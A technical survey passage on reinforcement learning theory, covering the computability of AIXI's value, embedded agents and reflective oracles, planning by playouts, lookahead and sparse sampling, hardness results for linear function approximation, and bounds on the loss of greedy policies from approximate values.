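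The general method in Leike and Hutter's proof is to estimate the value of every action to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. The best action may be worth ε/2 more than its estimate and the chosen one ε/2 less, so the chosen action is worth at most ε less than the best. The agent never has to establish that two values are equal. It can reduce ε over time at any computable rate, so that its loss approaches zero.

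A finite MDP whose numbers are all fractions does not have this problem, because its values are fractions too, and a computer can check whether two fractions are equal.

### Environments that stop

The definition of value matters because some programs stop producing output, for example by entering an endless loop. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to include them in its mixture. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1.

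The standard definition of value adds up rewards as far as some horizon, counts only the histories that reach it, and then moves the horizon to infinity. A reward therefore counts only if the environment goes on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment then continues forever without further rewards. Under the standard definition the first action has a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second. The recursive definition, which has the same form as the Bellman equation, counts each reward when it arrives, so the agent chooses the first.

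The recursive definition also makes values easier to approximate. Rewards are never negative here, so looking further ahead can only add to the total. Under the standard definition, looking further ahead can also remove rewards, because it excludes histories that end before the new horizon. The agent then has to take a limit over horizons, and the value at each horizon can itself only be approached as a limit.

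Researchers often interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that it may instead represent ignorance, since a program that stops producing output makes no further prediction. They then define value as the lowest expected utility over all the ways to distribute the missing probability among possible futures. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the agent receives no further reward in the worst future, just as in death, so this definition gives the recursive value.

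In other cases the two interpretations can lead to different actions. In one of the paper's examples, the reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. A safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time it has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. If an ending is interpreted as death, always choosing the risky action has a value of 2/3. If an ending is interpreted as ignorance and every possible reward is 1 or 2, the agent can count on at least 1 at each missing step, so always choosing the risky action has a value of 4/3 and the agent prefers it.

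The new definition also covers goals other than a sum of rewards, as long as the distant future matters less and less. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if acting for the first time at step t has value 1 − 1/t, waiting one more step is always better.

If a goal is non-negative and a program can approximate it from below, then a program can also approximate its worst-case value from below, with estimates that never fall. Under the death interpretation, negative rewards can destroy this property. Wyeth and Hutter note that the gain in computability does not directly improve the earlier result on ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability. They also concede that ignorance alone is no reason to assume the worst.

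### Why the agent cannot know when to stop

A limit-computable agent can act on its latest guess at any time, but it cannot tell how good that guess is. Suppose the programs that have reproduced its history so far have a total weight of 0.001, and programs with a total weight of 0.01 are still running without any output. The programs still running may never produce anything, or they may reproduce the whole history at the next moment and reverse the ranking of the actions. Waiting does not resolve all of them, because some will run forever without output and no algorithm can determine which.

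A discounting agent in a finite POMDP also faces undecidable questions, but it knows in advance how far to look ahead for a given accuracy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the difference between "pre-specified" precision and "arbitrary but unknown precision".

Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, no computable agent can always keep its loss relative to AIXI below 1/9. The agent receives a signal that singles out one program. In a heavily weighted environment, one action then gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The other gives a reward of 1 at every step if the program halts, and otherwise the environment ends. The better action is worth at least 1/8 more, so an agent whose loss is always below 1/9 would choose it and thereby solve the halting problem. A computer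 that could detect when its approximations were accurate enough could build such an agent, so no reliable stopping rule exists for these machines.

One way to restore computability is to give more weight to programs that run quickly, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's "speed prior" does. *From AGI to ASI* notes that such versions of AIXI remain impractical.

### When the agent is part of the world

AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI is harder to compute than these environments, so it does not consider any world that contains AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. A real agent is embedded, meaning its computations take place inside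 the world it is trying to predict.

The same problem arises when two AIXI agents interact, since each is part of the other's environment. Neither agent starts with a "grain of truth", a positive weight on its true environment, so the usual proof that an agent's predictions become accurate does not apply.

The most direct remedy is to predict actions and percepts together, as a single sequence with a single explanation. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider a trivial environment in which each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the whole series of correct rewards falls to zero. In AIXI's ordinary mixture, that probability never falls below the starting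 weight of this environment.

This failure requires an uncomputable sequence of actions chosen to cause it, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one itself. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 partly fixes the problem. Joint AIXI's predictions then become accurate in every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, but whether the same is true in environments with random outcomes is an open question.

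### Worlds that contain their own predictors

Adding AIXI to the list of things it considers does not solve the problem, because the addition changes the mixture and therefore the best policy, and the new best policy may again be missing from the list. A solution needs a class of worlds that already contains the agents optimal for that class.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs such classes for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. One construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. The oracle answers whether a given machine outputs 1 with a probability above some threshold, and the machine may consult the oracle too. A machine could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one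 half, and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering at random when the probability equals the threshold. If it answers by tossing a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so either answer is permissible.

Meulemans and colleagues also introduce an oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the mixture's own predictions. The mixture includes machines that consult this oracle, so the oracle must be consistent with predictions that depend on it. They prove that such an oracle exists. With either oracle, a world made up of these agents and a suitable environment belongs to the class of worlds the agents consider, and the agents' predictions converge to the truth.

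A reflective oracle allows agents to plan over an endless future, but it arbitrarily assigns the probability of programs that never halt. The new oracle leaves that probability out, but agents may consult it only a limited number of times per action. They can therefore only approximate a plan that looks a finite number of steps ahead, although they can look further and more accurately over time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for some universal machines, an agent that always looks the same number of steps ahead may never learn to act optimally, even by its own beliefs.

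Embedding also changes the values themselves, because an agent's action becomes evidence about the rest of the world. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it assigns a higher value to cooperating. The same reasoning can trap an agent that believes any departure from its habits would be a sign that it lives in a world without rewards. The agent then keeps to its habits and never gathers the evidence that would correct this belief.

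Neither oracle is computable. Wyeth and colleagues show that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. A computer can therefore approximate agents of this kind through guesses that converge, but it cannot compute how far off its current guess is.

An agent can still face the problem of self-reference without a model of the world. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent called AIQI that directly predicts the total reward following each action. It takes the action with the highest prediction but sometimes acts at random to explore. With suitable settings, its loss eventually stays within any chosen ε. No agent without randomness, including AIXI, can have this guarantee for ε below 1/4. The proof requires AIQI's set of possible predictors to include the correct one, but the correct predictions depend on how AIQI will act, which depends on its predictors. Kim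 and Lee also use a reflective oracle to meet this requirement.

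## How agents approximate value, and when a good approximation is out of reach

An agent that cannot compute its value function can estimate the values it needs by simulating what would follow each action, searching a limited number of steps ahead, or fitting a formula that predicts values from features of the state. Strong game-playing programs usually combine these methods. None of them works for every problem, because some value functions have no short description, and others have one that no agent can find efficiently.

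### Sampled playouts

An agent can estimate the value of an action with playouts, which are simulated continuations from its current situation. In each playout, the agent takes the action in a simulator and a fixed base policy makes every later choice. The agent runs many playouts for each action, averages their total rewards, and picks the action with the highest average. Each average estimates the action's value if the base policy takes over afterwards. The method needs only a simulator and a base policy, which may be crude.

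Tesauro and Galperin (1996), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, tested playouts in backgammon. They describe the method as a single step of policy iteration that the agent carries out only for its current position. They measured the average number of points each player gave up per move in about 800 test positions. They judged the moves against extensive playouts by TD-Gammon, Tesauro's neural-network program.

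| Base player | Loss per move, alone | Loss per move, with playouts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Linear network with added noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Linear network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Linear network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.0075 | 3.9 times |
| Small multi-layer network, playouts of 11 steps | 0.0152 | 0.0032 | 4.8 times |
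| TD-Gammon, playouts of 7 steps | 0.0120 | 0.0018 | 6.6 times |

Tesauro and Galperin estimate that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on this test. They are wary of the TD-Gammon result because the same network had produced the standard. But complete games gave similar results for the weaker players. The plain linear network lost to TD-Gammon by 0.52 points per game without playouts and played about evenly with it when using them. A 1994 talk by Galperin, published online as *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (2025), had already reported play at roughly the level of the champions of the time.

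Playouts take a lot of computation because chance affects each result. Two good backgammon moves often differ by only 0.01 points, while the outcome of a single game ranges from −3 to 3. Telling such moves apart takes 10,000 or more playouts for each, and a typical position has about 20 legal moves. Tesauro and Galperin saved time by dropping moves as soon as they looked clearly worse than the best one or practically equal to it. Even so, choosing one move took about a million decisions by the base player. With the simple networks, this took 5 to 10 seconds on 32 processors.

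More playouts reduce the noise, but they do not correct the base policy's mistakes. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 10 if the agent flips two switches in a row, and the base policy never flips a switch. Every playout that begins by flipping the first switch ends with no reward, because the base policy never flips the second. The agent would therefore estimate the value of the first flip as 0, however many playouts it ran.

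### Lookahead with an estimate at the end

An agent can avoid this mistake by considering its own later choices too. It builds a tree of possible futures to some depth, estimates the value of each state at the bottom, and works backwards, averaging over chance events and taking the maximum over its own actions at each step. This requires a model or simulator and a way to estimate the values at the bottom.

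In harvest-or-invest, running value iteration for k sweeps from zero is the same as looking k steps ahead and ignoring all later rewards. An agent starting from zero must look three steps ahead before it prefers to invest. If it starts with rough estimates of 10 for A and 15 for B, one step is enough, because harvesting scores 10 and investing scores 13.5. Decent estimates can therefore replace some of the search, and each further step of search discounts their errors once more.

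The tree grows exponentially with depth. With 20 moves at each of 25 steps, it has about 3 × 10³² paths, even without counting dice rolls. Playouts can reach this depth because they follow only a tiny fraction of the paths. Running 10,000 playouts for each of 20 moves takes about 5 million simulated steps.

The last two rows of the backgammon table combine both methods. Multi-layer networks were at least 100 times slower than linear networks, which made complete playouts impractical during a game. Tesauro and Galperin stopped each playout after a few steps and used the network's estimate of the position reached. This was at least ten times faster, because the playouts were shorter and their results varied less. The network's errors now affected the result, but the benefit of using a stronger network outweighed them.

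### Sparse sampling

Lookahead becomes harder when an action has many possible outcomes, since each one adds a branch to the tree. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) solves this by sampling. From the current state, the algorithm tries each of k actions C times in a simulator, and it does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth H. It then works backwards as before, using the average of the C samples in place of the true expected value.

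The running time is proportional to (kC)ᴴ, which does not depend on the number of states. C can stay the same however many states there are because the algorithm needs only the average value of the next states, not the probability of each. For the same reason, an opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is about as accurate for a large country as for a city.

Kearns and colleagues prove that C and H can be chosen so that the agent's loss is at most ε in every state, but the tree this requires is enormous. Suppose there are two actions, γ = 0.9, and rewards are between 0 and 1, so values can be as high as 10. For a permitted loss of 1, their formulas give a depth (H) of 79 and about 55 billion samples (C) per action at every node, for a total of roughly 10⁸⁷² nodes. An agent can use a much smaller tree, but without the guarantee.

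Without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid computation that grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, suppose a lock with two buttons opens after one particular sequence of 40 presses. There are about a trillion sequences, and the simulator returns a reward of 0 for all but one of them, so the agent can only keep trying sequences. To plan far ahead efficiently, an agent needs some regularity that lets it apply what it learns in one state to others.

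### Function approximation

Function approximation relies on such regularities. The agent chooses a formula or neural network with adjustable weights and fits it to a sample of states whose values it has estimated, for example by playouts. The result predicts the value of every state, including those the agent has never visited. In the linear case, the prediction is a weighted sum of features:

V(s) ≈ w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_d f_d(s)

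Suppose a factory has 100 machines, each working or broken, so it has about 10³⁰ possible states. If every working machine adds a fixed amount to the factory's value, 100 weights and a constant describe the whole value function, and the agent can work them out from the values of 101 well-chosen states. But if two of the machines can stand in for each other, the factory loses money only when both are broken. No choice of these weights can represent that, so the agent needs a feature for the pair. If it does not know which machines form pairs, it has 4,950 possible pairs to consider.

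*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) traces the method of approximating value with weighted features to the 1960s, when Bellman and others found that a few features often fit the value functions of large problems well. The method fails if no setting of the weights fits the value function, or if the sample values are wrong. Some training methods are also unstable and can make the weights grow without limit.

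### Simple worlds with complicated value functions

A world with simple rules can have a complicated value function. Feng and Zhong demonstrate this in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) with a world built around 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with three terms per clause can be made true. Each state contains a formula with n clauses and n variables, a true-or-false setting for every variable, and a step counter. The formula never changes.

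The agent first decides whether to try or to give up. If it gives up, it receives 0.5 at the end. If it tries, it sets the variables one by one and receives 1 at the end if every clause holds, and 0 otherwise. Nothing is random, and there is no discounting.

Suppose there are three variables, x, y and z, and the clauses are "x or y", "not x" and "not z". (A clause can repeat a term to reach three.) The agent can satisfy all three clauses by making only y true, so the starting state is worth 1 and the agent should try. If the last clause is "not y" instead, no setting of the variables satisfies all three, so the starting state is worth 0.5 and the agent should give up.

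In general, the starting state is worth 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.5 if it is not. Anyone who could compute the value function could therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. An estimate with an error below 0.25 would also be enough to tell the two cases apart. Applying the rules, by contrast, only requires setting a variable, advancing a counter and checking the clauses. Feng and Zhong show that a small circuit of logic gates can do all this with the same number of layers for any n.

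The optimal policy is just as hard to compute in this world, because anyone who knows the optimal first choice also knows whether the formula is satisfiable. In another of their worlds, the policy is easy to compute and only the value is hard. The state contains a logic circuit, and the agent picks gates to evaluate. It earns rewards once the final gate outputs 1. A good policy is to evaluate the gates in order, but the value of the starting state depends on what the circuit will output. Computing that output is P-complete, so parallel computation probably cannot speed it up much. Feng and Zhong conclude, under standard conjectures, that a neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can represent this policy but not the value function.

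Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, had found a smaller gap. In the environments they studied, circuits with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to represent the optimal action values. Feng and Zhong point out that the circuits no longer need that many if they can also use gates that take a majority vote. Ordinary neural networks can compute majority votes too, so they can represent those values.

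Even when a problem is NP-complete, someone with unlimited time might prepare a compact formula for each problem size in advance, which an agent could then use quickly. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, rules this out for a different family of worlds, in which no short description of a good policy exists. They contrast this with the problem of colouring a network of points in three colours so that no neighbours match, where a valid colouring is short to write down even if it is hard to find.

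Allender and colleagues base their construction on a conversation between a powerful prover, who wants to show that a statement is true, and a verifier, who has little computing power but can ask random questions. Such conversations can settle every problem in PSPACE. In the construction, the verifier's computation is the world and the prover is the agent, which receives a reward if it convinces the verifier. If a small circuit could play the prover's part well, anyone could run the conversation with that circuit and quickly decide whether the statement is true. Small circuits could then solve every problem in PSPACE, which researchers consider very unlikely.

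The result also covers policies that earn only a small fraction of the best possible reward, as long as that fraction shrinks no faster than polynomially. Allender and colleagues note that the worlds can be chosen so that every small circuit does very badly on a substantial share of starting states.

### Finding the weights when a short formula exists

Suppose now that a short formula does exist and the agent knows everything about it except the weights. The optimal action value of every action in every state is exactly a weighted sum of d known features, a condition researchers call linear realizability. If the agent could look up d suitable action values, it could solve for the weights. But the simulator returns only the next state and the immediate reward, while an action value also depends on the best choices at every later step.

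Weisz and colleagues prove that, even so, any planner that guarantees a small loss must in the worst case make a number of simulator queries that grows exponentially with the number of features or the horizon, whichever gives fewer queries. In the worlds they construct, moves are deterministic and only the rewards at the last step are random.

Each world has one secret action that is best in every state. Taking it gives an immediate reward and ends the game, and at the start it is worth at least 1/4 more than any other action. The agent can find it by chance, but there are exponentially many actions to try. The features point in almost perpendicular directions, so testing one action reveals almost nothing about another. A d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, even though at most d can be exactly perpendicular.

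The random rewards at the end also contain information about the secret action, but very little. The differences in value shrink by a constant factor with every step away from the start. If they halve at each step, a difference of 1/4 becomes less than one billionth after 30 steps, and the agent would need an enormous number of samples to detect it.

The number of actions grows exponentially with the number of features, but slowly at first. With 1,000 features, the construction has only about 2,450 actions, and an agent could try them all. With 5,000 features, it has about 9 × 10¹⁶ actions.

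*TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves a similar exponential lower bound without needing a large number of actions. The number of actions only has to grow as fast as the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, where d is the number of features and H is the horizon. For 10,000 features and a horizon of 100 steps, both are 10. If the number of actions is fixed and the optimal state values are linear in the features, a planner called TensorPlan needs only polynomially many queries. However, the number of actions appears in the exponent of this polynomial bound, so each extra action makes the bound much larger.

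### Enough data but too much computation

A small number of samples does not guarantee a short computation. In *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) study worlds with two actions, deterministic moves and random rewards, in which the optimal state values and action values are both linear in known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to identify a good policy, but Kane and colleagues prove that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that fast randomised methods could solve every problem in NP.

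Their proof again turns a formula into a world, this time one with at most one solution. It is easiest to follow with three actions. The state is a setting of the formula's v variables, and the agent flips one of the three variables in the first clause that fails. At least one of them must differ from the solution, so some flip always brings the agent closer. When the agent reaches the solution or runs out of time, it receives a reward of 1 with probability

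(1 − (t + m)/(H + v))ʳ

Here t is the number of steps taken, m is the number of variables that are still wrong, H is the horizon and r is a fixed exponent. If the agent plays perfectly, each step raises t by one and lowers m by one, so the probability stays the same. This probability is therefore the optimal value of the state.

This value is linear in the required sense, because multiplying out the expression gives a weighted sum of features that depend only on the current state. The unknown weights are products of up to r entries of the solution. With 20 variables and r = 2, at most 800 features are enough, but finding their weights amounts to finding the solution.

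The rewards barely help the agent. With these numbers and a horizon of 400, a starting state with six wrong variables has a value of about 0.97. If the agent runs out of time with six variables still wrong, its chance of a reward is about 0.001. The proof uses larger values of r, for which a polynomial-time agent almost never gets a reward unless it solves the formula.

Randomness in the rewards is crucial here. If the agent received the probability itself as a fixed payment, it could work out from a single payment how many variables were wrong, and soon find out which ones by comparing payments. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy found an efficient algorithm for any world with deterministic moves, deterministic rewards and linear optimal action values. Whenever a prediction fails, the exact result gives the agent a new equation for the weights, so with d unknown weights, predictions can fail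 at most d times.

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the earlier bound to exponential time. The theorem assumes a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than assuming NP ≠ RP. Moon's reported disproof of the original hypothesis also rules out the randomised version, because a method that uses no randomness is a special case of a randomised one. The theorem remains valid as a conditional statement, but it no longer shows that exponential time is necessary. The 2022 theorem needs only NP ≠ RP, which the disproof leaves open.

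### Which assumptions make planning efficient

With a simulator, an agent can plan efficiently if the action values of every policy are linear in the known features, which is a much stronger assumption than linearity for the best policy alone. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) ask whether efficient planning is still possible if the values are assumed to be linear only for a chosen set of policies, and the agent has to do nearly as well as the best policy in that set.

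They prove that this is NP-hard for a natural kind of set, in which each policy scores the actions by a weighted sum of features and takes the highest-scoring one. In the world used for the proof, the agent sets the variables of a formula one at a time, and its reward is the fraction of clauses that hold. For the two clauses "x or not y or z" and "not x or y or not z", six of the eight settings earn 1 and the other two earn 1/2. Each policy in the set corresponds to one setting of the variables. The policy's action values are linear in features that record which clauses already hold and what would satisfy the others.

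An agent that always came within 0.05 of the best policy would satisfy at least 95% of the clauses whenever all of them can be satisfied at once. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 7/8 of the largest number that can be satisfied.

This world is deterministic, but Wen and Van Roy's algorithm does not solve it. The policies in the set fix every choice in advance, whereas a policy that is optimal from every state must adapt to the variables already assigned, and its values need not be linear. Karimi and Tan also acknowledge that the features defining their policies differ from those describing the values, and they leave open whether the problem stays hard when the same features do both.

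| What is linear in known features | Further assumptions | Can an agent with a simulator plan efficiently? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | Random rewards, growing number of actions | No, it may need exponentially many queries |
| Optimal action values | Deterministic moves and rewards | Yes |
| Optimal state values | Fixed number of actions | Few queries, but no polynomial-time method if NP ≠ RP |
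| Optimal state and action values, in all states | Features known in advance | Few queries, but no polynomial-time method if NP ≠ RP |
| Action values of a chosen set of policies | Policies that follow the highest score | No, if P ≠ NP |
| Action values of all policies | None | Yes |

Other assumptions help by limiting how errors spread. An agent that estimates the value of an untried action by extrapolating from others can magnify its errors at every step. If every action's features are averages of those of a modest number of known actions, the agent never has to extrapolate. Weisz and colleagues report that Shariff and Szepesvári needed only polynomially many queries in this case. A large gap in value between the best and second-best actions also helps an agent with a simulator, but Weisz and colleagues note in their later paper that it does not help enough if the agent can only restart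 from the beginning.

All these results assume that the features fit the values exactly. If they fit every policy's values only to within ε, efficient methods guarantee a loss of at most about √d × ε, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is 100 times ε. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* shows that reducing the loss to about ε can take exponentially many queries.

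The number of queries an agent needs also depends on where the values are linear in the features. If the optimal state and action values are linear in every state, polynomially many queries are enough for any number of actions. If they are linear only in the states the agent can reach, it may again need exponentially many. The weaker condition is often more realistic. In robotics, for example, the set of reachable positions can have a complicated shape, and features that fit everywhere would have to capture that shape as well.

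## How errors in value become errors in choice

An agent with approximate values loses reward only when an error changes which action it takes. But even a small error can change a choice between actions of similar value, and the agent may face the same choice at every later step. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that small errors still cannot lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour, slightly improving a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas.

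### The greedy-policy bound

Suppose that every estimated state value is within ε of the true optimal value, and that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities. Then the greedy policy's loss in any state is at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

To prove this, take the state where the greedy policy loses the most value, and call that loss L. Let a be an optimal action in that state, and let b be the action the greedy policy takes.

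1. By the agent's estimates, b looks at least as good as a.
2. The estimated values of the next states are off by at most ε, and the agent multiplies them by γ. The total for b may thus be up to γε too high, and the total for a up to γε too low. If the agent acted optimally from the next step on, choosing b would cost it at most 2γε.
3. In fact the agent goes on following the greedy policy. From the next state on, this costs it at most L, since no state has a larger loss, and discounting reduces that to γL.
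4. So L is at most 2γε + γL, which rearranges to L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

The agent can lose up to 2γε at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). This bound is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.5, or half a percent of the largest possible value.

If the agent estimates action values instead of state values, the bound becomes 2ε/(1 − γ), because the errors are not discounted before the agent compares actions. Errors in the agent's knowledge of the rewards add to the loss in the same way.

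An agent cannot normally compute ε, because that would require the true values. Singh and Yee therefore bound it using a 1971 result by Porteus. If one more sweep of value iteration would change no estimate by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). For example, if γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the value error is at most 0.1 and the policy loss is at most 19.8.

The proof also works for some cautious agents. It uses only two facts about averages: raising outcomes never lowers the average, and adding the same amount to every outcome raises the average by that amount. Other ways of evaluating an uncertain future, such as averaging only the worst tenth of outcomes, share these properties. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, prove the same bound for agents that apply a measure of this kind at every step.

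Singh and Yee point out that an agent can have a small loss and still be far from succeeding at its task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away and γ = 0.9, the goal is worth about 0.005 at the start, so an agent that never moves towards it loses only that much.

### A case that reaches the bound

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2018) shows this with a family of examples, the simplest of which has two states. In the first state, the agent can stay, with a reward of −2γε per step, or leave, with a reward of 0. Leaving takes it to an end state, where it receives no further reward. Leaving at once is optimal, so both states have a true value of 0.

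Suppose the agent's estimate is ε too high for the state where it can stay, and ε too low for the end state. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, staying costs 1.8 per step. The agent compares:

- Stay: −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9
- Leave: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9

The two actions tie. If the agent always breaks the tie by staying, its total discounted loss is 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18, which equals the bound. The loss can be close to 18 even without a tie, because a penalty slightly below 1.8 makes staying look strictly better.

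The loss lasts only while the agent keeps using the same estimates. One more sweep of value iteration would set both to −0.9, and the agent would then leave.

### Why most errors cost less

An agent loses as much as the bound allows only if it makes the largest possible mistake at every step. Farahmand breaks down the loss in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, which makes this clear. At each step, the agent gives up the difference between the optimal action's value and that of the action taken, assuming optimal play afterwards. The policy loss is the discounted sum of these differences over the states the agent passes through. In the two-state example, the agent gives up 1.8 at every step, but it would lose only 1.8 in total if it made the same mistake once and then left.

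**Shared errors.** An error shared by all states cancels out when the agent compares actions, so Scherrer measures errors by their span, the difference between the highest and the lowest error. The loss is at most γ × span/(1 − γ). If an agent's estimates are all between 49 and 51 too high and γ = 0.9, Singh and Yee's bound allows a loss of 918. The span is 2, so the span bound is 18. In harvest-or-invest, the estimates after the first sweep are too low by 17 and 18. Singh and Yee's bound is then 324, the span bound is 9, and the actual loss is 8.

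The **action gap** is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If each action value is off by less than half the gap, the agent still chooses the best action, and more accurate estimates would not change its choice. With a smaller gap, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses little value. The largest losses occur when the gap is just small enough for the errors to reverse the ranking. In the two-state example, the gap is 1.8, the largest that errors of 1 in the next states' values can overturn at γ = 0.9.

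For problems with two actions, Farahmand proved a bound on the average loss from choosing the wrong one. The theorem assumes that the gap between the two actions' true values is rarely small. Specifically, the share of states with a gap between 0 and t, weighted by how often an optimal policy visits them, is at most proportional to t^ζ for some ζ. If the estimated action values are off by at most ε, a wrong choice loses at most 2ε and can occur only in states with a gap of at most 2ε. The average loss is therefore at most proportional to ε^(1 + ζ). If ζ = 1, reducing the value error to a tenth reduces this bound to a hundredth.

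Farahmand also ran value iteration on a chain of 500 states with random moves and γ = 0.95. After k sweeps, the value error had shrunk roughly as 0.95ᵏ and the policy loss roughly as 0.95 to the power 1.85k. At these rates, 50 sweeps reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 1%. This is a single small problem, but the result fits what Kaelbling, Littman and Moore reported from practice.

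When actions are continuous, such as prices or order quantities, there is usually no gap in value between the best action and the rest, because actions close to the best one are almost as good. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) instead uses how fast the value falls away from the best action and how smoothly the error varies across actions.

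Suppose a seller's profit falls by the square of the distance from the best price, which is 5. If the estimate for each price p is too high by 100 + 0.2p, the estimates near the best price are off by about 101, but the price that looks best is 5.1, and the seller loses only 0.01. A much smaller error can lead to a larger loss if it changes abruptly between prices. If the estimate is 0.5 too high at a price of 6 and 0.5 too low everywhere else, then 5 and 6 look equally good, and the seller may choose 6 and lose 1.

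Wang and colleagues derive the fastest rate at which the loss can shrink as data accumulate. With n samples, the value error typically shrinks as 1/√n. If the value falls off quadratically from its peak, the error changes smoothly, and few states have a nearly flat peak, the loss shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times as much data then reduces the value error by a factor of 10 and the loss by a factor of 100. This advantage can disappear if the error is jagged. Wang and colleagues show that the smoothness condition holds in examples of inventory control and service allocation, where the agent knows how the system works and has to learn only the distribution of demand or workload.

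A wrong choice in a state the agent never reaches doesn't reduce the agent's reward. But if the state is one step off the agent's path, an error in its estimated value may still reduce that reward, since an estimate that is too low may be the reason the agent never goes there. Estimates for states further from the path don't affect an agent that looks only one step ahead.

Training usually keeps the average error low over some sample of states, but the largest error may be much higher. Suppose the agent can move from its current state to any of 1,000 others, and training samples these evenly. An average error of 0.01 could mean that 999 estimates are exact and one is too high by 10. The agent might then go straight to that state. Guarantees based on average errors therefore include an extra factor, the concentrability coefficient, which measures how much more often the agent might visit some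 states than training sampled them. In this example, it is at least 1,000. Scherrer (2018) notes in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* that the coefficient can be infinite, for instance when every move has only one possible outcome, and the guarantee then sets no limit on the loss.

### Errors at every sweep

So far, the agent has had one set of estimates with a fixed error. An agent that runs value iteration with function approximation makes a new error at every sweep, because its formula cannot represent the updated values exactly. Each sweep reduces the old errors by a factor of γ and adds up to ε, so the total can approach ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). Putting this total into the greedy-policy bound gives a loss of up to

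2γε/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99, the factor is now 19,800.

A longer version of the stay-or-leave example shows how such errors build up. Four states, numbered 3 to 0, form a corridor, and state 0 is the exit. In state 3, the agent can wait, for a reward of −3.42 per step, or walk to state 2. From there, it walks to state 1 and then to state 0. Each walking step has a reward of 0, so all true values are 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent starts with exact estimates.

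Suppose the first sweep leaves the estimate for state 1 too low by 1 and all others too high by 1. The second sweep carries the low estimate back to state 2, where it becomes −0.9, and a new error of −1 lowers it to −1.9. The estimate for state 3 rises to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. In state 3, walking now scores 0.9 × (−1.9) = −1.71, and waiting scores −3.42 + 0.9 × 1.9 = −1.71, so the two actions tie. An agent that waits forever loses 34.2, although no sweep added an error larger than 1. As the corridor gets longer and the penalty for waiting rises to match, the loss approaches 180, the full bound for γ = 0.9.

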